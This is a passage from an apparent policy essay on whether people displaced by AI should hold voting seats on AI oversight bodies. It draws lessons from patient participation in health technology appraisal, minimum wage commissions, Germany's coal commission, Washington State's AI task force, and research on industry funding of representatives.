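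An AI body could copy this arrangement. A former call-centre worker could vote on rules for automated customer service, and a translator could vote on payment for the use of past translations. No member would have to speak for every occupation. But each temporary member would be new to the committee's methods and would leave just as she was getting used to them.

### Seats and votes in other countries

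*Evidence-Informed Deliberative Processes for Health Benefit Package Design* (Oortwijn, Jansen and Baltussen, 2021) compared the membership of appraisal committees in several countries in early 2021. The table combines its figures with the rules on patient participation.

| Country | Voting members | How patients take part | Status of recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| England | 24 | At least two lay members vote; patient experts speak but leave before the decision | Binding |
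| Germany | 13 | Patient representatives speak and make proposals but do not vote | Binding |
| France | 29 | Two patients and two consumer representatives vote | Advisory |
| Canada | 16 | Three patient representatives vote | Advisory |
| Scotland | 23 | Public members vote; patient groups and clinicians can submit a joint statement | Advisory |

Germany's Federal Joint Committee has five members from health insurance funds, five from hospitals, doctors and dentists, and three impartial members, one of whom chairs it. Since 2004, German law has let patient organisations send representatives who can speak, make proposals and stay in the room for the vote, but cannot vote themselves. They have more rights than NICE's patient experts but fewer than its lay members.

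A patient vote would rarely have changed the result in Germany. *Different Perceptions Of Additional Benefit By Payers And Providers* (Rasch, Julian and Ruof, 2025) examined the committee's 908 appraisals of medicines between 2011 and 2023 and found that the committee reached all but 66 by consensus. In each of those 66, the hospitals and doctors rated the medicine's benefit more highly than the insurers did, and the chair could settle the matter. If everyone else had voted as they did, a patient vote could have changed the result of at most about one appraisal in 14. The voting record cannot show how often patient representatives helped to produce a consensus through what they said beforehand.

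France and Canada give patients votes of their own. Patients and consumers had 14% of the votes in France in 2021, and patient representatives had 19% in Canada. *A comparative analysis of patient participation in health technology assessment systems worldwide* (Puebla, Korrodi-Gregório and colleagues, 2025) indicates that these arrangements have lasted, listing patient representatives as voting members in France and as committee members in Canada. Both committees only advise, while the English and German committees, whose recommendations are binding, reserve no votes on medicines for people with the disease. Four countries are too few to establish a pattern, but a government may find it easier to give patients votes on a body it can overrule.

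Scotland has added something like a separate council for individual medicines. Since 2014 its medicines body has held Patient and Clinician Engagement meetings on treatments for very rare conditions or for the end of life, usually after an unfavourable first review. Patient groups and specialists write a joint statement about benefits that the cost-effectiveness figures may not reflect, and the main committee considers it before deciding. Patients do not have to make their case alone to two dozen committee members, and a clinician is with them to answer technical questions.

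Puebla and colleagues cite the Scottish meetings as a case where patients have influenced recommendations. But Scotland introduced the meetings as part of a wider effort to make more of these medicines available, so any later rise in approval rates could have come from other parts of that effort. The joint statement is the attractive feature for displaced people, because former insurance clerks and a labour economist could write one together on what a proposed rule would mean for insurance clerks.

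### Rare diseases and routine procedures

The largest study of patients' influence at NICE covers two programmes. One appraises treatments for very rare diseases for both effectiveness and cost. Its committee reads submissions from patient groups and hears patient experts in person. The other checks whether new surgical and similar procedures are safe and effective, without considering cost-effectiveness. Its committee mostly reads short questionnaires that patients have filled in.

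Livingstone, Verdiel and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of the impact of patient input in health technology assessments*, asked committee members how much difference patients had made to ten pieces of guidance on rare diseases and 26 on procedures. Some NICE technical staff also answered the questions on procedures. For most topics, people filled in the questionnaire as soon as the discussion ended, and about 94% responded.

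| Reported impact of patient input | Rare diseases (87 responses) | Procedures (440 responses) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 35% |
| Very little | 8% | 25% |
| Some | 25% | 22% |
| Moderate | 54% | 14% |
| Significant | 13% | 5% |

In the detailed results, 35% of respondents answered that there was "no impact" on procedures and 25% answered "very little". The article combines these figures in one place and reports that 60% saw no impact. Some of those who saw no impact explained that patients' comments agreed with the published evidence. A committee member who found that agreement reassuring might have answered differently.

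Only 7% of responses on procedures (20 of 307) agreed that patients had changed the recommendation. The figure covers 19 procedures because an earlier version of the form did not produce comparable answers. It is a share of responses, not of recommendations. With about 16 responses per procedure, the 20 could have come from just two procedures where most respondents saw a change, or from one or two people on each of the 19. A larger share, 16%, thought patients had changed the guidance in some way, often because the committee added a comment to it.

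Even for rare diseases, patients who influenced the discussion did not necessarily influence the result. Livingstone and colleagues asked 21 respondents whether patients had significantly affected the recommendations, and four said yes. For six later topics, they asked instead whether patients had helped clarify the estimates of the health gained and its cost. Of 66 respondents, 26 said yes, 30 said no and 10 did not know.

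The comments on the forms are more informative than the percentages. Strimvelis, a gene therapy for children born with almost no immune system, was available only in Milan. Families told the committee they would gladly travel there, and that without the therapy they would have had to move to a distant British hospital anyway. The committee also had to judge whether treated children returned to nearly full health, because if they did, its rules allowed it to give more weight to benefits far in the future. One respondent wrote that it would have been close to impossible to get a feel for this without hearing from patients and clinicians.

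Patients also influenced guidance on using mesh to repair vaginal prolapse. In questionnaires, they drew attention to long-term complications, and the committee discussed their answers at length and added a comment to its guidance. Respondents who had read the questionnaires disagreed about whether they were evidence of a hidden harm or part of a campaign. One noted a higher complication rate than in the published studies, while another described the testimony as the consistent view of "a vocal group".

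#### Why thin evidence leaves more room for patients

Livingstone and colleagues suggest three reasons for the gap between the programmes. The committee on rare diseases has a broader remit, involves patients earlier and more directly, and usually has fewer published studies to draw on. Because the programmes differ in all three ways, the survey cannot show how much each difference contributes to the gap.

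The third reason is plausible on statistical grounds alone. If a complication affects 3% of patients, there is a 22% chance that nobody in a trial of 50 people will have it, while at least one person in a trial of 1,000 almost certainly will. A committee with only the small trial therefore has much more to learn from patients than one with the large trial. The procedures offer some further support, because respondents on several of the topics where patients had most influence said that the patients' comments helped to confirm the other evidence, sometimes because the published studies were poor.

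The Specialised Healthcare Alliance's *Progress report. Strengthening the patient voice in NICE's decision making* (2025) similarly argues that hearing from people with rare diseases is especially important because patient numbers are small and the data are uncertain. The alliance campaigns for these patients, so its position is unsurprising, but the merit of the argument does not depend on who makes it.

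If the same holds for AI, displaced people will add most on questions that few researchers have studied. Statisticians can already estimate unemployment, but they know far less about what firms tell staff before introducing an AI system, or how often firms quietly ask former employees to come back and correct the system's mistakes. To make good use of a displaced member, an AI body would put those questions on its agenda before much research on them has been published.

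### The patient a committee hopes to meet

For *Decision making in NICE single technological appraisals* (2017), Hashem, Calnan and Brown observed committee members at work, which can reveal things members would not write on a survey form. Between 2012 and 2014, the researchers followed three medicines through nine meetings, including the closed sessions, and carried out 41 interviews.

Most committee members said patients helped them understand a disease. But the committees preferred patients who had lived with the condition and could also speak confidently to a room full of specialists. One woman impressed a committee with her energy and her knowledge of her illness. She said afterwards that she had not been a typical patient, and wondered whether an older person should have gone in her place.

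Two other patient experts, from different appraisals, left feeling that the committee had not needed them. A committee member asked one patient expert whether a technical description of how patients progress was reasonable, and she had to say she could not comment. Some members objected to emotional pleas from people who had never taken the drug, and several distrusted patients whose organisations received money from its manufacturer.

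The clearest sign of tokenism came in a closed session, when the committee's chair said that a medicine was not innovative but wanted to mention that a charity considered it ground-breaking, so that nobody could accuse the committee of ignoring patients. In another appraisal, however, the chair urged colleagues to be more flexible about a doubtful model of patients' quality of life because a patient expert had argued so well. Patients' influence seems to have depended partly on the chair and partly on the price, since one of the medicines was so expensive that probably little anyone said could have prevented its rejection.

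Hashem and colleagues conclude that NICE's procedures marginalise patients. Their observations of closed meetings are valuable because few outsiders see them. But only three of the 41 interviewees were patient experts, which is not many for a general claim about how patient experts feel. NICE has also changed its procedures since 2014, for example by meeting patient experts beforehand to discuss their evidence. In 2019–20, 96% of patient experts rated their experience as good or excellent, according to Norburn and Thomas. That is an improvement, although patient experts can have a good experience even when the committee disregards their evidence.

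A body that oversees AI would probably develop the same preference. Engineers and officials may prefer a displaced programmer who can discuss model evaluations and stays calm when describing her redundancy. She may also be someone who finds another job within months. A warehouse clerk who is angry and has never read a policy paper could have more to tell them.

#### Silence and a favourable decision in the Netherlands

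Patients may also have influence that nobody mentions. In the Netherlands, a committee of eight to ten outside experts advises the health minister on which treatments basic insurance should cover. Kleinhout-Vliek, de Bont and Boer (2021), in *Necessity under construction*, observed the committee's 2016 meeting on eculizumab, an extremely expensive drug for two rare blood diseases. The committee had already discussed the documents at a closed meeting without patients.

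A patient, the mother of a young patient and a doctor spoke at the open meeting. The mother described how her daughter's illness began at age one, and the committee then sat in silence for some time. Several members thanked the speakers. The speakers had argued that coverage was a matter of justice and would be best for society, but the committee did not take up either argument. One member repeated the appeal for compassion, and nobody discussed it further.

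Yet the committee recommended that insurance keep paying for the drug, on the understanding that research would continue into when patients could safely stop taking it. Shorter treatment would cut the cost. Patient organisations had helped start this research with clinicians, and the committee spent most of its discussion on it. The organisations may therefore have had more influence through the study they brought than through anything their speakers said that day.

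In interviews, members explained why they had kept quiet. One compared the committee to generals, who must decide where the bombs fall and should not see "the mess it creates". Another said that hearing from patients challenged members to justify their position properly. If that is right, testimony can improve the reasons for a decision without changing the decision. But this was a single appraisal with patients in the room, and no one can know what the committee would have recommended without them.

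### What the paperwork records

Researchers who cannot attend closed meetings can look for patients' influence in the published guidance. *What Is the Impact of Patient Voice on NICE Recommendations*, a 2025 conference poster by Jalan, Shan and Owens-Smith, examines 30 recent NICE appraisals of medicines for conditions other than cancer in this way. It rates patients' impact as high in about 30% of appraisals, moderate in 40%, and low or unclear in 25%. A high rating meant that the final guidance mentioned what patients had said and that their input had helped to shape the recommendation.

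These ratings are the judgements of three consultants reading official documents, and they are slightly inconsistent. By the poster's definitions, high and moderate ratings both required a mention of patients in the final guidance. Together those ratings covered 70% of appraisals, but only about 60% of the guidance documents cited patients. The larger problem is that committees know people will read the guidance. The chair who wanted to mention the charity's opinion purely to avoid criticism would have raised that appraisal's score by doing so.

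Most appraisal bodies leave less evidence than this of how they use patients' contributions. Puebla and colleagues compared 56 appraisal systems in 37 countries and found that 93% involved patients or the public in some way, and that more than half had them on their committees. Only four systems (7%) explained how they had used what patients contributed. Their ranking puts NICE first, but it rewards formal arrangements such as seats, votes and training, so a committee could score well while ignoring everything its patient members said.

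### Witnesses and members

Nearly all of this research is about patients and relatives who could give their views but not vote, including the patient experts in Hashem's study, the families who described Strimvelis and the mother in the Netherlands. In *It's not evidence, it's insight*, Staley and Doherty asked nine NICE committee members about another form of input without a vote, written statements from patients. The members said that the statements gave context to the other evidence, which was also the most common answer in the survey by Livingstone and colleagues. None of this shows what would happen if the patients could vote, so it isn't evidence for or against voting seats.

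The best evidence on members comes from a change in what lay members do. Until 2008 none of them had the job of presenting patients' evidence to the committee. NICE then tried out such a job, called lay lead, and in 2012 surveyed all 117 members of its medicines committees. Norburn and Thomas report that, of the 88 who replied, 66% thought the lay lead had made the committee more aware of patients' concerns, and 74% thought it had improved how NICE dealt with those concerns. One lay member said the climate for lay people had greatly improved.

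This survey is limited evidence, because NICE ran it on its own reform and asked for opinions. Still, the lay members had the same votes before and after 2008, so any improvement came from giving them work to do. A displaced member of an AI body might likewise achieve more if she were responsible for collecting and presenting evidence from others who have lost work than if she were only one voter among thirteen. She would need time and staff, which a fee of £150 a meeting would not cover.

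### How to find out whether decisions improve

Committee members' opinions cannot show that patients improve decisions. Members may overestimate patients' influence out of politeness, or underestimate it because they like to think they relied only on the data. Even when they are right that patients changed a recommendation, the new recommendation could be worse. A moving account might persuade a committee to fund a treatment whose cost leaves less money for other patients, who were not there to speak.

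Comparing appraisals with and without patient experts would be no better, because NICE leaves the experts out of the simplest cases. Researchers would need to decide at random which appraisals patients attend. Antoine Boivin and colleagues ran a trial of this kind in Quebec, although it was about priorities for local health services, not medicines. *Involving patients in setting priorities for healthcare improvement* (2014) covered 172 people in six communities. Groups that included patients put more emphasis on access to primary care and support for people managing their own illness, while professionals on their own favoured the technical quality of treatment for single diseases. Involving patients raised the cost of the process by 17%. The trial showed that patients can change what a group chooses, but it did not show that the new choices improved anyone's health.

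A similar trial of real appraisals would need about 620 with patients and 620 without to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 70% to 77% in the share of treatments that committees recommend. At 80 appraisals a year, that would take more than 15 years. NICE might also reasonably refuse to exclude patients from decisions about their own treatment.

A quicker test would be to give several panels the early evidence on treatments whose long-term results are now known. Half the panels, chosen at random, would also get patients' accounts from the time. If those panels were better at predicting which treatments would disappoint or cause harm, the accounts would have improved their judgement. Vaginal mesh would be unsuitable because panel members would remember how it turned out, but there must be many less famous examples. Some panels could also include a patient with a vote, to test the effect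 of seats as well as testimony.

Working committees could learn something about what patients contribute with much less effort. Each member could write down a provisional recommendation before hearing from patients and another afterwards. Some would change their minds anyway during the discussion, so the chair could toss a coin to decide whether patients or clinical experts spoke first. An AI body with displaced members could do the same from its first meeting, and within a few years it would have better evidence on what those members contribute than NICE has collected about patients in more than 25 years.

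## Worker votes on public commissions

Some public commissions give workers votes on rules for a whole economy, so they resemble an AI regulator more closely than company boards or medicines committees do. Two of these commissions set minimum wages, and a third planned the end of an industry whose workers knew they would lose their jobs.

### Britain's Low Pay Commission

The Low Pay Commission has advised the British government on minimum wage rates since 1998. Three of its nine members have a union background, three come from business, and three, including the chair, are independent. They all sit in a personal capacity, so a union official can agree to a rate that her own union considers too low.

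The commission has made its recommendations unanimously nearly every year. Some unions were campaigning for more than £4 an hour before its first report, but all nine members settled on £3.60. The commission pays for research, and its members travel together to meet low-paid workers and their employers, so both sides argue from much the same facts. They also have a tactical reason to agree, since ministers could use a split report to justify whatever rate they preferred.

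Even a unanimous report does not bind ministers. In 1998 the commission recommended £3.20 an hour for workers aged 18 to 20. The government set £3.00 and applied it to 21-year-olds as well. In 2015 the chancellor, George Osborne, announced a higher "National Living Wage" without waiting for the commission to propose one. Since then, ministers have chosen what share of typical earnings the minimum wage should reach, and the commission has mainly advised on how fast to get there. The main adult rate rose by nearly 10% in both 2023 and 2024, and its starting age fell from 23 to 21 in April 2024. The rate has been £12.71 an hour since April 2026.

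The worker members have therefore had more say over the pace of increases than over the target. It is hard to tell how much more, because a unanimous recommendation does not show which side gave way.

### Germany's Minimum Wage Commission

Germany's minimum wage commission has three members from unions, three from employers, a chair, and two academics who advise but cannot vote. The chair abstains at first. If the two sides cannot agree, the chair proposes a compromise, and if that fails to win a majority, the chair votes. The government can adopt the commission's rate or keep the old one, but it cannot set a different one.

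The employers and unions agreed in 2016, 2018 and 2020. Parliament then overrode the commission's timetable and raised the minimum wage from €10.45 to €12 in October 2022, a 15% increase. When the commission met in June 2023, the employers wanted to calculate the next increase largely from the old €10.45 rather than €12. The unions wanted at least €13.50 to make up for high inflation. The chair, Christiane Schönefeld, proposed €12.41 for 2024 and €12.82 for 2025. She and the employers voted for the proposal, and all three union members voted against it. For a full-time worker, the gap between €12.41 and €13.50 was about €190 a month before tax.

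Two years later the commission was unanimous again. In June 2025 it chose €13.90 for 2026, a rise of 8.4%, and €14.60 for 2027, a further 5.0%. The unions had the same three votes as in 2023, when they got rises of 3.4% and 3.3%, but in January 2025 the commission had adopted 60% of median full-time pay as one of its benchmarks. The Social Democrats, who were in government, were also pressing for €15 and threatening to legislate again, so the employers had good reason to prefer a compromise to another vote in parliament.

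### How often a single vote decides

A vote is pivotal if changing it would change the result. When the two sides of the German commission disagree, the chair's vote is always pivotal.

On a 13-person committee that decides by simple majority, a single displaced member's vote decides the outcome only if the other 12 split six to six. If each of the 12 votes yes with a probability of 0.5, independently of the others, 924 of the 4,096 equally likely combinations of votes produce that split, a chance of 22.6%. If each votes yes with a probability of 0.7, the chance is 924 × 0.7⁶ × 0.3⁶, or 7.9%.

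Real committee members do not vote independently. If seven of the other 12 always vote together, the thirteenth member's vote never changes the outcome.

Other voting rules change these odds considerably.

| Rule | Yes votes needed | Others vote yes with probability 0.5 | Probability 0.7 | Probability 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 7 of 13 | 22.6% | 7.9% | 0.05% |
| Two-thirds majority | 9 of 13 | 12.1% | 23.1% | 2.1% |
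| Unanimity | 13 of 13 | 0.02% | 1.4% | 28.2% |

A two-thirds rule helps a lone member when most of the others lean towards a proposal but some have doubts. A unanimity rule makes her vote pivotal mainly when everyone else already agrees. The percentages understate her influence under unanimity, because she can block any proposal. The others therefore have a reason to negotiate with her before they vote, and her veto may affect every draft even if she never uses it.

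But the other 12 members have the same veto. If the law doesn't cover severance pay for people replaced by AI, a displaced member who wants a rule on it must persuade all of them, including any employers. Unanimity favours members who are content with what happens if the committee does nothing. It would help her much more on a body whose approval companies needed before they could use a system, because her veto would then block the system.

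A second seat can more than double how often displaced members decide a vote. If two displaced members vote together and each of the other 11 members votes yes with a probability of 0.5, the pair decides the result 45% of the time. If that probability is 0.7, the pair decides the result 19% of the time, compared with 7.9% for a single displaced member.

These figures don't count the right to put items on the agenda, which can matter more than the vote. The economists Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal explained why in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (1978). Suppose employers can replace staff with AI without notice. The displaced member wants six months' notice, the committee's middle member wants two, and everyone votes for whichever option is closer to what they want. If the displaced member cannot get the subject onto the agenda, the notice period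 stays at zero. If she can, and the others may amend her proposal, they will settle on two months. If they must accept or reject it as it stands, she can get almost four, because the middle member prefers anything under four months to none.

### The German coal commission

In June 2018 the German government appointed the Commission on Growth, Structural Change and Employment to decide when the country should stop burning coal for electricity and what to do for the regions that mined it. The commission had 28 voting members and three members of parliament who could speak but not vote.

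The voting members came from industry and energy associations, unions, environmental groups, research institutes and the mining regions. Three were union officials, from the national federation DGB, the services union ver.di, and IG BCE, which represents miners. Two people who lived beside the mines held seats themselves. Antje Grothus in the Rhineland and Hannelore Wodtke in Lusatia, near the Polish border, had both campaigned against the expansion of open-cast mines.

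The commission adopted its final report on 26 January 2019 by 27 votes to one. It recommended that Germany close its last coal power station by the end of 2038, and review in 2032 whether it could do so by 2035. The federal government was to spend €40 billion on the mining regions over 20 years. Workers would not face compulsory redundancy, and older ones would receive payments until they drew a pension.

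Wodtke cast the only vote against the report because it did not guarantee that villages in Lusatia would be spared from demolition for mining. The members from environmental groups voted for it but recorded their objection that 2038 was too late. Grothus also voted for the report, which described saving the Hambach Forest, near her home, as desirable. In 2021 the Lusatian mining company LEAG dropped its plan to mine under the village of Proschim, so Wodtke got much of what she had wanted.

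#### What the workers received

Parliament turned most of the recommendations into law in 2020. Coal workers who lose their jobs at 58 or older can receive payments for up to five years, at a total cost of up to about €5 billion. The €40 billion for the regions comes to €2 million for each of the about 20,000 people who worked directly in lignite mining and lignite power stations, but it goes to projects such as railways and research institutes rather than to the workers.

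With three of the 28 votes, the unions had a place to negotiate, but much of the bargaining power behind these results came from outside the commission. In 2015 the government had planned a levy on the oldest coal power stations, then dropped it after IG BCE brought about 15,000 people to a protest in Berlin. Everyone on the coal commission knew that the union could do this again, and that the premiers of the mining states would fight any plan that offered their regions too little.

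People displaced by AI have no union to organize mass protests for them and no regional premier to take up their case. They are also harder to plan for than coal workers. The coal commission knew years before anyone lost a job which power stations would close and roughly how many people worked in each.

#### What happened afterwards

The government departed from the deal even though the commission had approved it almost unanimously. In January 2020 several former members, including one of the four chairs, complained publicly that the planned closures were slower and less steady than the commission had agreed. They also objected to the opening of a new coal power station, Datteln 4. In 2022 the federal government, the state of North Rhine-Westphalia and the energy company RWE agreed to end coal power in the Rhineland by 2030, eight years early, while Lusatia kept the 2038 deadline.

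Two economic research institutes, IWH in Halle and RWI in Essen, are evaluating the regional spending for the government, and in 2023 they considered it too early to measure effects on growth and jobs. Joachim Ragnitz of the ifo Institute in Dresden has argued that much of the money goes to local public projects that will do little to replace industrial jobs. If he is right, the commission was better at securing money than at making sure it was well spent. Climate researchers have criticised the 2038 date as too late for Germany to do its share under the Paris Agreement. The commission had no seats for the people this delay would harm most, many of them young or not yet born.

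### Canada's Sustainable Jobs Partnership Council

Canada has a permanent version of this kind of body, though it is less ambitious and has no deadline to negotiate. A 2024 law created the Sustainable Jobs Partnership Council to advise the federal government on jobs in the move to a low-carbon economy. The government had filled ten of its 13 seats when the council wrote its first annual report in late 2025, and the council had to write to the minister to ask for the other three.

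Three of the ten members of Canada's Sustainable Jobs Partnership Council have union backgrounds, according to its *Annual Report*. They are Bea Bruske, president of the Canadian Labour Congress, Gavin McGarrigle of the private-sector union Unifor, and Lionel Railton, formerly of the operating engineers' union. Railton co-chairs the council with Michelle Llambías Meunier, who heads Quebec's main employers' association. Members do not speak for their organisations. Employment and Social Development Canada's *Government of Canada creates new Tripartite Advisory Council for Labour Policy* (2026) lists six members of that council, including Bruske and Llambías Meunier. Governments often choose the same few leaders to represent labour and business, and those leaders have limited time for any one council.

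The council has met displaced people, but as witnesses. In October 2025, shortly before its members met laid-off workers from a General Motors plant in Ingersoll, Ontario, the company confirmed that it would permanently stop making electric delivery vans there. The workers and their union representatives told the council that Ottawa should have built more charging stations, favoured Canadian-made vehicles, and got firmer commitments from General Motors in return for public money.

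The council's recommendations include steady investment in electric-vehicle infrastructure, public purchasing of Canadian low-carbon products, and "strong and enforceable guarantees for job creation". These are close to what the workers asked for, but unions and environmental groups had been asking for similar things for years, so the meeting may have confirmed the council's views more than it changed them. The council also recommended income support for people moving to new careers and flexible early retirement. Its advice does not bind the government, so the workers' ideas needed support first from the council and then from ministers.

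### Washington State's AI task force

The most direct evidence on AI comes from Washington State, where a labour representative had a vote on a 19-member task force from 2024 to 2026. The task force could only recommend laws to the legislature and the governor. The Attorney General's Office, which ran it, lists Cherika Carter, secretary treasurer of the Washington State Labor Council, as the one member for "Statewide Labor Organizations". At least five members worked for technology companies or business associations, including a Salesforce director who held the seat for the LGBTQ+ community.

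The law that created the task force allowed pay for members who had low incomes or "lived experience", if financial hardship might otherwise keep them from taking part, according to a Washington State Legislature summary. A displaced member could therefore have qualified for pay.

#### Eight easy votes

The Washington State AI Task Force's *Interim Report* (2025) includes the official record of that year's votes in an appendix. The task force approved all eight recommendations put to it in 2025. The narrowest vote, on making police disclose their use of AI, was 11 to 3, so no single member's vote decided any of the outcomes.

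Carter's influence came earlier, when subcommittees drafted the recommendations. She co-chaired the labour subcommittee with Crystal Leatherman of the Washington Retail Association. They proposed an independent group of workers, unions, employers and others to write guiding principles for AI at work. The proposal passed 13 to 0 on 25 September 2025, with two abstentions and four members absent. A labour leader and a retail lobbyist had already agreed on the text, which probably explains why nobody voted against it. Their agreement may also explain why the text was mild, since it would have created another advisory group and placed no duty on any employer.

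The proposal still failed in the legislature. Supporters tried to add workplace guidelines to a bill on grants for AI companies, but a committee rejected the amendment, according to *Washington State AI Task Force Final Report* (Brewer, 2026), an update for insurance agents by their lobbyist.

#### Two harder ones

Labour brought its more ambitious proposals to the task force in its last months. Washington's unions had been backing HB 1622, a bill that would make most state and local government employers bargain over their use of AI. It passed the state House in 2025, mostly along party lines, then stalled in the Senate. Its sponsor took the idea to the task force that November. As April Sims, the labour council's president, explained in GeekWire's *AI bargaining bill returns as Washington lawmakers weigh new rules*, public employers already had to bargain over changes to pay, hours and conditions,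 but only after introducing the technology. The bill would have required them to bargain before introducing it.

Carter presented a narrower version on 10 April 2026, limited to AI that directly affects pay, performance evaluations or job security. She drew on her years as a pharmacy technician, when a union represented her while new technology came in, according to Citizen Portal's *Task force debates extending bargaining rights when AI affects wages and evaluations* (2026). Opponents replied that bargaining could delay useful tools, such as software that finds leaks faster. Some members complained that the draft lacked citations and a clear threshold for when an employer would have to bargain.

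The second proposal came from the subcommittee on government, which Carter also co-chaired. It would have required public bodies to give unions six months' notice of important changes involving generative AI, a figure taken from a directive that already applied to the state's executive agencies (Citizen Portal, *Task force weighs 6‑month labor notice for state AI use*, 2026). A technology industry group called such a long period unusual. One senator suggested "meaningful advance notice" instead, saying six months might be too short for some tools.

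Both proposals failed at the task force's final meeting on 24 April 2026.

| Recommendation | Yes | No | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules for companion chatbots | Majority | Not given | Adopted |
| Six months' notice to unions | 8 | 9 (1 abstained) | Rejected |
| Guidance on data centres | 6 | 10 | Rejected |
| Bargaining over AI in the public sector | 3 | 12 | Rejected |
| Permanent advisory body on AI | 15 | Not given | Adopted |

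The Washington Attorney General's Office (2026) confirms in its announcement of the final report that the task force adopted the recommendations on chatbots and the advisory body, but does not mention the recommendations that failed. The vote counts come from Citizen Portal's *AI task force backs standing advisory body* (2026), an AI-written summary of the meeting that gets the day of the week and the chair's first initial wrong, so the counts could also be wrong.

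If they are right, the vote on notice shows how weak a single seat can be even when the result is close. Assuming Carter voted yes, the proposal would have failed without her vote too, while any one of the nine opponents could have carried it by switching. Replacing an opponent with a second labour member would have turned an eight-to-nine defeat into a nine-to-eight win, if the task force needed only a majority of the votes cast. Adding a labour seat without removing anyone would have produced a tie. On bargaining, five opponents would have had to change sides.

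Labour may have lost the vote on notice because the proposal fixed the period at six months. In Romer and Rosenthal's terms, Carter's subcommittee had the power to propose, but it may have asked for slightly more than the middle member would accept. A three-month period, or the senator's vaguer wording, might have won a ninth vote. This is a guess, because some opponents objected to the cost and the burden on agencies and might have rejected any notice period.

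#### The body that survived

The proposal for a permanent advisory body won easily, perhaps because it threatened no one's interests. Citizen Portal's *Task force backs a permanent advisory body to monitor AI* (2026) reports that at the 10 April meeting, members had preferred an advisory body to an agency with oversight powers and had worried about who would pay for it. One member of the public told the final meeting that changing an oversight body into an advisory one was "watering down" its power. Brewer notes that by August 2026 no legislator had introduced a bill to create the advisory body.

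The task force has since disbanded. GeekWire's *As Washington state's AI task force winds down* (2026) reports that a new technology policy team in the Attorney General's Office will continue its work. The legislature had enacted four of the task force's 11 recommendations in whole or in part. Those four concerned chatbots, health insurers' use of AI, police disclosure, and sexual abuse images of children, and none was mainly about work.

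Labour did get a survey from the task force. It began in January 2026, asked about workers' experience of AI, and was also open to unemployed people and students about to look for work, according to The Stand (2026), the labour council's news site. The task force published the results with its final report. A survey can reach far more displaced people than a council can seat, and a future labour member could use the answers to fill the kind of evidence gaps that members complained about in April.

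Unions won a stronger protection by lobbying the legislature. In its 2026 session, the legislature banned the use of port funds to buy automated cargo-handling equipment, according to the Washington State Labor Council's *Legislative Report* (2026). The task force had made no recommendations about ports. Lobbying did not guarantee success either, and HB 1622 failed for a second year in the same session.

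## Whether seats invite capture

Labour lost both of its harder votes on Washington State's task force, which does not suggest capture. But the task force could only make recommendations, so nobody had much to gain by capturing it. A regulator that licenses AI systems or fines their makers would be a more attractive target.

Seats for displaced people could lead to capture in two ways. AI companies might win over the person in the seat, whose support would make the companies' position more credible because she has lost work to AI. Or she might stay loyal to displaced people and help steer the body towards their interests at everyone else's expense. If the body's remit includes employment, a member who argues for better severance pay is doing her job. Such advocacy becomes capture only when the body starts to approve or block AI systems for reasons unrelated to its public purpose.

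### How industry money reaches a representative

Groups of patients or displaced people struggle to raise money from their members, who are ill or out of work, and those who recover or find jobs tend to leave. A company can cover half of such a group's wages with a sum that is trivial to the company. *Association between commercial funding of Canadian patient groups and their views* (Lexchin, 2019) reports that many Canadian patient groups turned to drug companies after the federal government cut their funding in the mid-1990s.

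A group that receives a grant from a company may soften its position or stop raising awkward subjects to keep the money. Companies can also fund groups that already agree with them, which lets those groups hire staff and put forward candidates for seats while critical groups stay small. This influence is hard to detect because every representative would be sincere.

*Financial relationships between patient and consumer representatives and the health industry* (Khabsa, Semaan and colleagues, 2019) describes some extreme cases. The American Pain Foundation, which got 90% of its 2010 funding from drug and device companies, played down the harms of opioid painkillers and supported the industry in court. It closed in 2012 after a US Senate committee asked about its finances. In Quebec, a cancer coalition lobbied the health minister to pay for three lung cancer drugs that the province's appraisal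 body had rejected as poor value. The makers of all three drugs helped fund the coalition, which got about 60% to 65% of its budget from drug companies. The coalition's records show persistent lobbying of insurers to pay for cancer drugs but no attempt to get manufacturers to lower their prices.

### How common the ties are

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks committees of outside experts to vote on questions such as whether to approve a drug. The law requires the committees to include consumer representatives, and the FDA has also appointed patient representatives to them since 1991.

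Kanter and Mankowitz (2026), in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, studied 234 of these committees' meetings between 2013 and 2022. They checked whether the representatives led or regularly took part in advocacy groups that received drug-company money in the year of the meeting. At 38% of meetings, at least one representative was active in such a group. At 11% of meetings, or about 25, the group had received money from the company whose drug the committee was reviewing.

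The true figures are probably higher, because Kanter and Mankowitz assumed that a group had no company donors if they could not identify any. Their figures for single committees are less reliable, because only 39 people filled the consumer seats at 224 meetings. One or two long-serving members could explain why, for example, consumer representatives had ties to industry-funded groups at 89% of the nervous system committee's meetings.

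A representative's tie to industry may be to a competitor of the company seeking approval. Graham and colleagues (2016), whose study Khabsa and colleagues review, found conflicts of interest in 61 of 315 appearances by patient and consumer representatives. Only seven involved the maker of the main drug under discussion, and the rest involved competitors, whose money might make a representative less keen on the drug.

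Funding was even more common among the organisations that advise NICE in England. *Financial interests of patient organisations contributing to technology assessment* (Mandeville, Barker and colleagues, 2019) traced the income of 53 patient organisations that had contributed to 41 appraisals. Of these, 38 (72%) had accepted money from the maker of the treatment being appraised or of a competing product in the year of the appraisal or the year before. Drug-company money typically made up only about 3% of an organisation's income, but one organisation got nearly 70% of its income from three manufacturers.

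NICE's committees knew about only 30 of the 144 financial interests that Mandeville and colleagues identified, partly because NICE's rules did not require organisations to declare 71 of the other 114. At the time, NICE asked about funding only when an organisation nominated someone to give evidence in person, so an organisation that sent a written statement did not have to mention it. NICE has since added a question about company funding to its form for patient organisations.

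Companies may find it easier to influence who speaks at a public hearing than who sits on a committee. Mass General Brigham's *Those with Positive Experiences or Conflicts of Interest* summarises a 2025 study by Leah Rand and colleagues of 1,481 testimonies at FDA committee meetings. Of the speakers, 82% supported approval of the drug and 43% disclosed a conflict of interest, usually drug company money received by them or their organisation. Speakers with a conflict were 11% more likely to support approval. These figures imply that roughly 87% of speakers who disclosed a conflict supported approval, compared with 78% of the rest, so money does not explain most of the support.

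Who chose to speak probably explains more of it. Among patients and relatives with experience of the drug, often through a clinical trial, 99% wanted the FDA to approve it. People the drug had harmed or not helped had less reason to attend, and some may have been too ill. A hearing on AI and jobs could be unbalanced in the same way if most speakers came from retraining courses that had found them work.

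### Whether ties change votes

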